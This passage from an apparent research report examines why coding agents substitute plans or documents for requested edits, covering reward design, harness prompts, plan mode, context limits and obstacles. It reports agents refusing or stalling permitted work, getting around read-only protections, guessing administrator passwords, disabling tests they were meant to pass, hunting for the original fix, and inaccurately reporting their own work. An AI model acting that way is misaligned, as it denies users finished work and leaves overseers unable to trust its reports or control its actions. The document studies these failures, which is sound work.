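The last two rows show that a lenient grader does not necessarily encourage substitution. If it is as lenient towards failed edits as it is towards plans, attempting the task still has a clear advantage. The problem arises when the grader detects the error in a broken patch but does not mark down a plan.

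The model is also based on the assumption that doing the work leaves worse text behind, but an agent can make the change and then describe it well. If the text scored the same whether or not the agent did the work, the threshold with equal weights would be 0.2, entirely because writing alone takes less effort.

If rewards like these cause substitution, it should be most common on tasks the agent rarely solves and should decline as agents improve, even if the reward stays the same. That would fit Tekofsky's impression that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer in the AI Village, although better training could explain it equally well.

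### When every attempt fails

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The usual formula subtracts the average from the reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards vary. Training then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

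Suppose the agent makes four attempts at adding retries to the HTTP client, three with broken edits and one with only a plan, and all four fail the tests. Every outcome score is 0, so the outcome doesn't affect how the attempts compare once the average is subtracted. Ignoring effort, the plan scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for its text, and each broken edit scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The average is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the plan and −0.58 for each edit. Training then makes the plan more likely, even if one of the edits needed only a one-line fix.

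Giving the text score a tiny weight does not help in such a group. With a weight of 0.01, the rewards differ by only 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference and the plan still gets +1.73. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training LLM judges, avoids this with a variant that rescales each part of the reward separately within the group, applies the weights, and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. A lightly weighted text score would then stay small next to results from groups where some attempts pass and others fail.

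*CoDA* (2025), a system in which a planner hands subtasks to an executor, has a reward that could favour writing over doing. The reward scores the answer from −3 to 3 and gives up to 2 more points for correctly formatted output from the planner and the executor. Leaving aside a third part of the reward, for refining information, a completely correct answer without the formatting earns 3, while a completely wrong answer with perfect formatting earns −1. Formatting therefore never outscores a correct answer, but if every answer is completely wrong, it can raise the score from −3 to −1.

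If all four attempts in a group fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score, so training makes none of them more or less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), which does not concern coding agents, notes that a binary reward treats all wrong answers alike. Tests therefore discourage an attempt that only writes a plan only if another attempt in the group passes. Adding a penalty for effort makes the problem worse, because the plan usually takes the least effort of the failed attempts and so scores highest among them.

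Models fail every attempt at some tasks because the tasks themselves are flawed. When the Qwen Team sorted tasks by how often its model solved them, the tasks with no successes included a much larger share of poor ones. In *The Verification Horizon*, poor tasks include those with instructions only a few words long, references to private Slack discussions, or tests that check something other than what was requested. Removing such tasks from training would avoid wasted attempts and should also leave fewer groups of attempts in which text or effort alone determines what the model learns.

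### Why tests should discourage substitution

The main objection to the reward explanation is that an agent cannot pass a well-built test by writing about the task. The Qwen Team makes its test-based tasks from real fixes, and each task's tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. An agent that writes RETRY_PLAN.md and leaves the program unchanged submits code that the team already knows will fail. With this kind of reward, writing alone gets no reward, so training should push the agent towards editing code.

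*The Verification Horizon* reports cheating that supports the objection. A model trained without monitoring used suspicious shortcuts, such as searching for the original fix, in an average of 37.76% of runs across three benchmarks. Such agents have learned to get a passing patch by any available means, which is very different from offering a plan. The monitor checked for shortcuts to a pass, so it could have missed agents that substituted a plan for the work, but the tests did not reward a plan over a patch. When training penalised the shortcuts, the share of issues solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

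Even graders that never run the program may push an agent towards writing code. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, the models wrote more and more code to raise their scores from judges that relied on source code and screenshots. A judge that also operated the page in a browser avoided this. On larger projects, an LLM evaluator often read the code without running anything and passed programs that looked right but did not work. Both kinds of grader overrated code, but an agent that had written only a plan would have had no code for them to grade.

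If training rewards lead agents to write instead of doing the task, this should happen mainly where graders judge the agent's messages or documents, or where tasks have no tests. Ordinary requests often lack a ready-made test, but many of the training tasks most similar to everyday bug fixing have one. Rewards could therefore explain why an agent writes instead of fixing a simple bug only if a habit learned on other tasks carried over to bug fixing.

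Skills learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that after a simulator was given reinforcement learning on terminal tasks alone, its score on simulating software engineering tasks rose from 52.0 to 63.5. This is only weak evidence that an acting agent would carry a bad habit from one kind of task to another, because the result concerns a useful skill in a simulator.

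### What developers have disclosed

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes some of the rewards Cursor used to train its coding agent. They include extra rewards for coding style and communication, which could act like the text score in the model above. But Cursor also penalises the agent for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This penalty discourages substitution more directly than the other disclosed rewards because it makes an abandoned plan score worse than no plan, although an agent could also avoid it by never writing a to-do list.

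Cursor also charges the agent for effort. The penalty combines the length of its reasoning, tool calls, tool output and final message with the number of calls and turns. If x is this combined effort, the penalty is:

`C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]`

Cursor chooses k and q so that the penalty rises more slowly as effort grows. The first few tool calls therefore add more to the penalty than the same number of calls late in a long run. This is meant to make the agent quick on easy tasks while letting it work longer on hard ones. A short plan still gets a smaller penalty than a long series of edits, but the difference is less than it would be if every call added as much as the first.

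During training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such behaviour. It also tests whether the agent wrongly edits code when a user has only asked a question. Training hard against unwanted edits could make an agent too hesitant to act, but Cursor describes the test as an evaluation and reports no such side effect.

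Cursor's description of these rewards omits their weights, so outsiders cannot calculate a threshold for its model. The prompting guides from OpenAI and Anthropic cover how to instruct the models but do not explain how the companies trained them. No developer appears to have published an experiment that changes a reward and measures how often the agent writes instead of acting.

In records of real use, Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections concerned agents' inaccurate reports of their own work. This pattern would be expected if training improved code, which tests can check, faster than it improved honest reporting. But the researchers did not compare models, so they cannot connect the trend to any company's training rewards.

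## How instructions, modes and wording turn a task into a writing task

Training gives a model its general habits, but the same model can respond to the same user request by editing a file in one session and writing a plan about it in the next. The difference can come from the text that the harness sends with the request.

Any of four layers can change what the model takes "add retries to the HTTP client" to mean.

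| Layer | Who controls it | How "add retries" can become a request for text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer of the harness | It has the agent hold back until the user gives an explicit order |
| Mode | The user, or sometimes the harness | Plan mode is on, so the agent should investigate without editing |
| Instruction files | Whoever maintains the repository | A rule requires a design document before any new feature |
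| The request | The user | The user adds a word such as "review" or "suggest" |

Users mostly see their own words, so when other instructions or the mode cause an agent to write a plan, it looks to them as if the agent disobeyed. But if plan mode has removed the agent's editing tools, for example, the agent could not have made the change, and the fault lies in the setup. An evaluator therefore needs to see the whole prompt and know the mode before deciding that an agent wrote about a task it should have done.

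### The system prompt

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic provides two opposite samples for handling unclear requests. One favours action and has the model use its tools to find missing details instead of guessing. A developer who adopts the other to stop unwanted edits can expect more suggestions and fewer changes.

Anthropic's guide covers its current models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 up to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It gives no rates, and its wording is inconsistent. According to the text, Claude "sometimes" offers suggestions when a user asks for them but wants edits, but the example is labeled as one where Claude will only suggest. Anthropic also advises developers to tone down old prompts that pushed for thoroughness, because its 4.6 models are more proactive and may overreact to them. An instruction that corrected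 one model for doing too little may therefore make a later model do too much.

OpenAI's Codex guide, which names gpt-5.3-codex as the current Codex model, is firmer. Its starter prompt, developed from the default prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tells the agent to "deliver working code, not just a plan" by default and to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions. Before finishing, the agent must mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled. It should also avoid promising tests or large refactors unless it will do them immediately.

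In the guide, OpenAI also advises developers to remove any instruction to communicate an upfront plan or give status updates during a run, because such instructions can make the model stop before it has finished. OpenAI doesn't explain why this happens, but a model that has to announce its plan may do so in a message with no tool call, which ends the turn in Codex before the model has written any code.

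This warning probably applies mainly to older Codex models. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI advises against prompting for updates on versions before gpt-5.3-codex but allows it from that version on. The guide's migration steps still include the general warning without a version number. Anthropic gives nearly the opposite advice for Fable 5.1, which writes few updates between tool calls, and recommends explicitly asking for progress text. Developers who move a prompt from one company's model to the other's should retest whether runs finish.

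OpenAI also recommends making the agent more autonomous for evaluations, though it notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. This makes sense because nobody answers questions during a benchmark, but a benchmark run with a highly autonomous prompt could understate how often the same model stops to ask or propose in an ordinary session.

### Plan mode and the Cursor report

In Codex, a user turns on plan mode with the `/plan` command or Shift+Tab, according to OpenAI's *Best practices*. Since the mode is a toggle, a user could easily leave it on and then ask for an edit.

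Something like this may have happened in *Agent creates planning .md file instead of applying code directly*, a bug report on Cursor's forum. The user, running version 2.0.77 on Windows, had set no rules asking for plans. Their prompt asked the agent to review the code in a file and implement a fix, and ended with "Apply the changes directly." They expected a diff (a display of the changed lines) or an immediate edit, but report that the agent always created a Markdown file with a plan or explanation first.

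Cursor's support first suggested that plan mode "might be turning on by accident". The same reply then stated as fact that the words "review" and "implement" had made the agent switch into plan mode automatically. Support offered three fixes:

- check that the mode selector shows Agent rather than Plan;
- replace "Review the code and implement the fix" with "Fix [the issue] in [filename]";
- switch to Agent mode by hand.

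The user said they would try this, but the thread closed automatically with no result posted. Nobody in the thread posted an action log or described reproducing the problem, so the diagnosis is only a suggestion.

Another plausible explanation is that the selector was already on Plan. The model may also have taken "review the code" as a request for a written review, which would make REVIEW.md a reasonable response to half of the prompt. Or the model may have tended to write Markdown files, as users reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report doesn't name the model, and the user gives Cursor's Auto setting as an example of how to reproduce the problem.

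Support's advice changes the wording and the mode together, so it would not have identified the cause even if it had worked. A better test would keep the selector on Agent, confirm that the harness stays in that mode, and change only the wording. If "review and implement" still produces a plan file and "fix" doesn't, the wording is affecting the model without any change of mode. Keeping the original wording and changing only the mode would test whether the mode has its own effect.

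It is also unclear whether the agent substituted a plan for the code. The title describes a planning file "instead of" code, but the steps to reproduce mention a file "first" and don't specify whether edits followed. If they did, the agent wrote an unwanted plan and then did the work. If plan mode blocked the edits, the agent was following its mode, and the harness prevented it from applying the changes directly as instructed.

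### Instruction files

A repository's instruction file is usually called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. Codex collects these files from the user's home folder and from each directory between the top of the repository and the current one. It inserts them before the user's request as messages in the user's role, so a rule a colleague wrote months ago reaches the model in the same role as the request itself. Files in more specific directories override more general ones, and OpenAI has trained the model to follow these files closely.

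OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* includes a rule of this kind, which has the agent use a planning document for complex features and significant refactors, "from design to implementation". The agent must decide whether retries count as a complex feature, and if it decides they do, it starts by writing a document. The closing phrase makes clear that the agent should go on to build the feature. A team that shortened the rule to "write a plan for complex features" would leave the agent to guess whether the plan was the whole job.

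A single rule in such a file can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut each one partway through and had another model continue it, playing the user and making up the results of the agent's tool calls. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Without a rule, the three tested models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. When project instructions forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs.

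The rule in this experiment stopped the agent from taking an action, and the researchers did not test a rule that requires a document. But a model that so reliably obeys one line about file permissions would probably also obey "always write a design document first", even when the user would rather skip the document.

OpenAI recommends keeping AGENTS.md short, adding rules only after repeated mistakes, and stating in the file what "done" means and how to verify it. Defining "done" this way is an easy safeguard against getting a plan instead of code. If the file says a feature is finished when its tests pass, a plan doesn't count as finished work.

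### The user's words

The request can be ambiguous even when every other layer favours action. For example, people use "review" to mean either reading code or reading it and fixing what is wrong. Under OpenAI's starter prompt, which uses the first meaning, Codex should respond to a review request mainly with its findings, ordered by severity, followed by any open questions. A user who types "review the HTTP client and add retries" has asked for written findings and an edit, so an agent that returns only the findings has not completed the task.

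A clear finishing condition avoids much of this. OpenAI suggests that Codex users include a goal, the relevant context, any constraints and a "done when" line in a prompt. For the retry example, that line could be "done when the client resends a request after a temporary server error and all tests pass".

The layout of a prompt may also matter. Anthropic notes that a prompt's formatting can influence the response's formatting, so removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the response. A request laid out like a specification, with headings and bullet points, might therefore encourage the agent to write a document. This is speculative, because Anthropic's remark is about formatting and doesn't cover whether the agent edits files.

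Models also respond differently to the same wording, so a phrase that leads one model to write a plan might lead another, more prone to editing, to change files. In another scenario, Lim and Neo had the simulated user ask only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent had no reason to change anything. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, Kimi K3's reasoning identified the user's message as a question but raised the possibility that it was "inviting a solution", and the model then edited a file.

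An LLM judge produced these counts, and a person checked only ten of the 300 runs. The person agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments, Markdown or a context document, which the person did not consider a real change. The researchers kept the judge's stricter count because their rules covered any file. Some of the counted edits were therefore documentation that nobody had requested, and the figures overstate how often a question led to a change in the program.

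### When a plan file helps

Agents should still write plans for some tasks. OpenAI lists skipping the plan on complex, multi-step tasks among the common mistakes of new Codex users. Its PLANS.md guide, which recommends gpt-5.2-codex, provides a long template for a plan file that the agent writes and then follows. According to OpenAI, a very similar template has enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI gives no comparison run without a plan file, so the template's contribution is unknown.

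The template has several features that keep the plan from becoming the end product:

- There are separate instructions for writing a plan, discussing it and implementing it. During implementation, the agent must not ask the user for next steps and should "simply proceed to the next milestone".
- Each milestone needs its own way of checking that it works.
- The plan must describe success as something a person can observe. In OpenAI's example, someone starts the server, opens a particular address and gets a successful response.
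- A progress section with timestamps must show what the agent has finished and what remains.

The template also requires every plan to contain enough for a newcomer to restart the work from that file alone. Plan files are most useful for such restarts, because a long task may exceed the model's context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once. Plans also help when somebody wants to check the approach before an expensive run, or when the agent must build a prototype to test whether an idea is feasible. For retries in a single file, writing the plan would probably take longer than making the change. OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex likewise has the agent skip its planning tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks.

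However, the template requires a lot of writing. Besides the progress section, the agent must maintain a decision log, a list of surprises and a retrospective, keep the whole document consistent after each revision, and add a note explaining what changed. An agent could do all this diligently while making little progress on the software. The ticked boxes are also the agent's own claims, so anyone checking the work should carry out the plan's acceptance steps instead of counting the ticks.

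### How much wording changes behaviour

No published experiment appears to vary the wording of a request and count how often agents write a plan instead of making the requested change. The closest large study, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures the opposite problem, in which agents do more than the user authorised. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent deletes the junk, but also an old file that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system.

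One study tested 76 scenarios in Claude Code with three models. Each scenario had two versions of the prompt, one with a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user had authorised and one without it. The study counted the runs with at least one out-of-scope action.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
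| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1% "on Claude Code", is for GLM-4.6, not an Anthropic model. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is smaller but substantial, and all three differences are statistically significant.

The effect nearly disappeared in the main benchmark, which has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four harnesses. Qu and colleagues varied how clearly the prompt stated its limits, along with four other features, such as the complexity of the files and the number of distractions. In Claude Code with GLM-4.6, prompts that stated no limits led to out-of-scope actions 2.6 percentage points more often than prompts that stated them explicitly. The difference for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Whether the prompt was ambiguous, terse or verbose also made no detectable difference.

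The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the larger effect as an upper bound for cases sensitive to consent. Results on this smaller set were also unstable. Without the consent block, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs under one random seed and 6.6% under another. Wording can therefore matter a great deal in particular situations, but the 17-point effect is a poor estimate for the average request.

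The choice of harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. There was no sign that asking first led to fewer finished tasks. Averaged over the three models tested in all the harnesses, agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The comparison is imperfect, though, because agents in OpenHands had twice as long per task and the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

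These figures support the idea that the text and software around a request can change what an agent does. They don't measure how often agents substitute writing for the requested work, because the study did not record whether agents that failed to do the work handed over writing instead. A consent block that left out a necessary file might well make an agent describe an edit it was supposed to make, and that would be easy to test with the same paired prompts.

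### Editing when the user wanted a plan

Agents also make the reverse mistake and start editing in plan mode. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user had not expected. It found 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts. Of these cases, 52 (0.8%) involved an agent acting outside its assigned role or mode, and the paper's example is an agent making changes in plan mode. The category also includes other behavior, such as rewriting a text when the user wanted only advice, so there were probably fewer than 52 plan-mode cases.

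For a survey, researchers had a model turn real Reddit reports into short scenarios. In one, a user puts Claude Code into plan mode and asks for a step-by-step plan. The agent instead rewrites a TypeScript file and tries to run several commands, including one to commit its changes. The user rejects most of the actions because the harness is set to require approval. The scenario is a composite, so it can't show how Claude Code enforces plan mode. But an agent with no editing tools could not have rewritten the file, so plan mode in this account must have been partly an instruction the model could ignore.

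Failures to act appear more often in the data. Agents stopped before the task was complete in 301 cases (4.5%), a category that includes handing unfinished work back to the user. In another 81 (1.2%), they asked for confirmation when they should have gone ahead. These Reddit counts don't establish that agents stop too early six times as often as they break out of plan mode. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, and the answers had almost no correlation with the counts. The participants rated stopping early and asking unnecessarily as less severe than most other failures, so people may seldom post about them.

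Users often respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions. Among participants who had experienced the failure they were asked about, this was the most common longer-term remedy, at 36% of their suggestions. One participant, whose agent had over-engineered a change, now tells it not to write code until the two of them have agreed on the scope. If the participant saved that rule in AGENTS.md, an unattended run would probably stop after proposing a scope.

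## What makes an agent stop acting during a run

A coding agent can have clear instructions, the right mode and all the tools it needs, start the work, and still produce a document instead of a change. In these cases, the cause arises during the run. The agent may reason about what would happen instead of trying it, run short of context, or hit an obstacle. Most studies of these causes measure whether agents stop too early or too late, and only occasionally record whether they wrote a document instead of doing the work.

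### Reasoning in place of tool calls

Many current models write out their reasoning before each action, and they can go wrong by predicting what a tool call would return and treating the prediction as fact. For example, an agent asked to add retries to the HTTP client might reason that the change would break a test, work out a way around the imagined failure, decide that the workaround is too risky, and end the run with a message explaining its conclusion, without ever running the test.

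Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this habit overthinking. They ran 19 models on issues from SWE-bench Verified and studied the trajectories, which number 4,018 in the paper's abstract and 3,908 in its results. They describe three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent makes longer and longer plans and carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for any results.
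- **Premature disengagement:** the agent ends the task because it predicts that its fix works, or that it cannot solve the problem.

Premature disengagement can directly cause an agent to write documentation or a plan instead of doing the requested task. Analysis paralysis can do the same if the run ends on a plan. Rogue actions are a different problem, in which the agent does too much at once.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's, although 20 is a small sample. The scoring instructions allow any number of summaries and long plans, as long as actions follow. An agent that repeatedly applies the same failing fix scores 0, while one that declares success without applying its fix scores 10. The score is therefore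 a poor measure of how much an agent writes.

Models with higher average overthinking scores solved fewer issues. For each additional point in the score, the solution rate was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because small models scored higher and also fail for many other reasons. The scoring method also creates part of the correlation, since a run that ends without applying a fix scores high and cannot solve the issue.

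The researchers also used the score to choose between runs of OpenAI's o1:

| Method | Issues solved | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run at high reasoning effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two runs at low effort, keeping the lower-scored one | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three runs at low effort, keeping the lowest-scored one | 30.3% | $1,200 |

The costs of the last two methods are exact multiples of $400, so they appear to exclude the cost of running the judge. The results suggest the score is useful for picking the better of several finished runs, but they don't show that an agent would solve more tasks if it reasoned less. At low reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score (2.77) than at high effort (2.43).

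Native function calling, where the model issues tool calls in a structured format, made a larger difference. With it, high-effort o1 solved 47.7% of issues and its average score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole gain, because it raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

These models are all old now, and the study doesn't seem to have been repeated on current ones. Evidence from 2026 on Claude Code suggests that too little reasoning can also make an agent stop. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse logs from 6,852 of their own sessions. They had written a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to keep working. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, by which time the estimated length of the model's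 reasoning had fallen by about three quarters.

The analysis reports no firings before 8 March, but this is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent earlier, because the user wrote the script in response to it. Usage also rose from about 1,500 model requests in February to 119,000 in March. The categories listed for the 173 firings add up to only 149. The analysis links the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning, but Boris of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changes only what users see.

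Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms a reduction in reasoning. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April, after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Reasoning in the logs was already getting shorter from late February, so this change cannot account for the whole decline. Anthropic did not report how often either setting led the agent to stop early.

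Whether an agent stops acting may depend more on what it concludes than on how long it reasons. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to delegate a question to a search tool. It concluded that the online document it needed was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching. This is a selected example from question answering, but a coding agent could make the same mistake by deciding, without trying, that it has no permission to edit a file.

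*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that coding agents succeed more often when they gather context before editing, so a slow start is not a warning sign in itself. However, an agent that spends its first ten steps predicting what files contain instead of reading them is not gathering context.

### Running short of context

A long run can reach the model's context limit, or context window, which is measured in tokens (word fragments). The agent may then stop early as follows:

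1. Every file the agent reads and every command's output takes up part of the window.
2. The model estimates how much room is left. Some harnesses report the remaining capacity after each tool call, a feature that *LOCA-bench* (2026) calls context awareness.
3. If the model judges that the rest of the task won't fit, it starts to wrap up by summarising its progress, listing next steps or taking shortcuts.
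4. It sends a closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the run.

An agent may wrap up too early, while its context window still has plenty of room. Developers call this context anxiety. Wrapping up is reasonable when the window is nearly full, because a good summary lets another session continue the work.

The best-known account is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

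Sonnet 4.5 also wrote files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md without being asked, and did so more often near the end of its context window. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. But Cognition saw the model become more decisive about implementing fixes as the limit approached, so a shortage of context can lead to rushed edits as well as documents.

An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition added a second reminder at the end. Cognition got better results by turning on a version of the model with a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as though it had plenty of room. The usable space was no larger than before, which suggests that the model had been wrapping up early because of its estimate of the space left. This evidence comes from one company,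 which published no rates.

Anthropic saw the same problem in its own long coding runs with Sonnet 4.5. Compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier history and the same agent carries on, did not solve it. Anthropic had to use context resets, which start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a file describing the state of the work. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, which made the resets "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

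*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured context anxiety more systematically, but on puzzles. Six models solved Tower of Hanoi problems, which involve moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but all the problems fitted well within the models' limits. A panel of language models then looked for statements that the task was too long to complete.

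Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up in this way in 73.4% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3%, compared with only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the model expressed such a concern, after controlling for the model and the number of disks.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this partly to poor estimates. Models that expressed the concern overestimated the tokens their answers needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But a model that overestimates by 24% would wrongly rule out only tasks that need more than about 81% of the available tokens (1 divided by 1.24), and these puzzles needed far fewer. The researchers also asked for each estimate after the model had answered, so the estimates don't establish what the model expected when it gave up.

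They did show that training can change the behaviour. They fine-tuned a small open model on correct solutions that contained no such concern. On puzzles with seven disks, a size not in the training examples, the rate of the concern fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy on those puzzles rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the model's failures there had another cause. The models in this study had no files to edit, and giving up on a puzzle is at most loosely related to substitution.

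The most useful evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, by Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026). The team gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their own history with summaries, limited the context to 64,000 tokens, and recorded what each model did after a first warning that the context was nearly full. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized parts of their history and kept working.

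Wrapping up under pressure has therefore not disappeared, but this result differs from Cognition's because the limit was real and the benchmarks were document research and machine-learning competitions rather than ordinary software changes. In document research, the answer is the deliverable, so an agent that answers early may do the task poorly but hasn't substituted something else for it. The study does not report how often Opus gave up on work it could have finished.

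The prompt's wording also affected when models compacted. The standard prompt told them to consider compacting only after using 85% of their budget. Without that instruction, Opus first compacted at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, and Kimi K3 at 29%, compared with about 84% when Kimi had the instruction. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi may have learned to save tokens unnecessarily because its training penalized long runs. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with the usual automatic compaction.

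### Obstacles

If the system denies an edit or a test command fails, the agent can try another approach, retry or stop. It can still write after every other action has failed, so a blocked run can easily end with a diagnosis, a plan or instructions for the user. A run can also end this way when nothing is blocked but the task is too hard for the model. This is consistent with the reward threshold in the training section, since writing earns more reward than an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

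Whether such a document is an honest report or a substitute for the requested work depends on what the agent could still have done. The table applies this distinction to the request to add retries, using the kinds of obstacle in the benchmark from *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| What the agent meets | Honest ending | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The source folder is read-only, and only an administrator can change that | A report of the blocker and the access needed | Not possible, because the agent cannot make the change |
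| The agent can edit the client but cannot read the tests | A patch, with a note that it is untested | A report about the tests and no patch |
| The first commands fail, but a retry would work | A patch, after retrying | A request for help and no patch |
| The client already retries | A report that no change is needed | Not possible, because no work remains |

In the second row, even a truthful report is substitution, because the obstacle prevented only the testing.

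An agent can also stop because of an obstacle that doesn't exist. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 tasks to three agent frameworks, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and studied the 104 failures in 204 runs. In one failure, the user asked the agent to check whether some data had a linear relationship. The planning model asked the user to confirm that it should use linear analysis, which the task had already specified, and the work halted until somebody replied. This is substitution, since the agent had permission and the means to proceed.

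The study also found that GPT-4o sometimes produced a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for confirmation or because its safety rules led it to refuse web scraping. This may explain why the smaller GPT-4o mini often did better. In the TaskWeaver framework, for example, GPT-4o mini completed 6 of the 12 web-crawling tasks and GPT-4o completed 2. Lu and colleagues do not count how many failures came from unnecessary requests for confirmation, and both models are long out of date.

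Newer coding agents more often have the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues added twelve kinds of obstacle to 102 solvable repair tasks and collected 19,371 runs from eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each obstacle, they defined what an agent would have to see to know that it needed outside help. With a read-only folder, for example, a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions would be enough.

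When only outside help could solve the problem, agents saw enough evidence that they needed it in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7 or 8 of an allowed 80. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Only 1.34% stopped before they had enough evidence. These early stops are not substitution, because the agent could not have made the change.

The closest cases came from runs where agents had a tool for handing a problem to a person. The tool cut the share of runs that used up their allowance from 34.0% to 6.7%. But in ten runs, the agent asked for help and submitted an empty patch, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. These runs are substitution because the agent could have written the fix after retrying. They make up about 0.6% of the roughly 1,630 runs with temporary faults and the tool available, and nine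 of them came from GPT-5.6 Terra.

These figures suggest that obstacles rarely cause substitution in well-specified bug fixes. Obstacles may cause it more often when the request is vague or when no test shows that the work is unfinished. The eight models don't include the newest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

*Termination Lag* (2026) also concerns agents that stop late, after they already have a correct patch. It cites work by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. An instruction never to stop could therefore prevent early stopping but cause other failures. In the obstacle experiment, some agents that kept going guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such action that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. The handoff tool reduced the share of runs with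 these actions from 3.89% to 0.68%.

Reporting an obstacle honestly can also help an agent finish the work. Chen and colleagues added reminders that prompted a small Qwen model to review the evidence it had collected, and they removed the obstacle whenever the model asked for help appropriately. With the reminders, the model completed 21.8% of the blocked tasks, compared with 7.6% without them. The reports described the obstacle well, but 35.7% of those rated gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the reports without seeing which model had written each one, but it gave its own the highest marks, so the comparison between models may be unreliable.

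### When notes help and when they displace work

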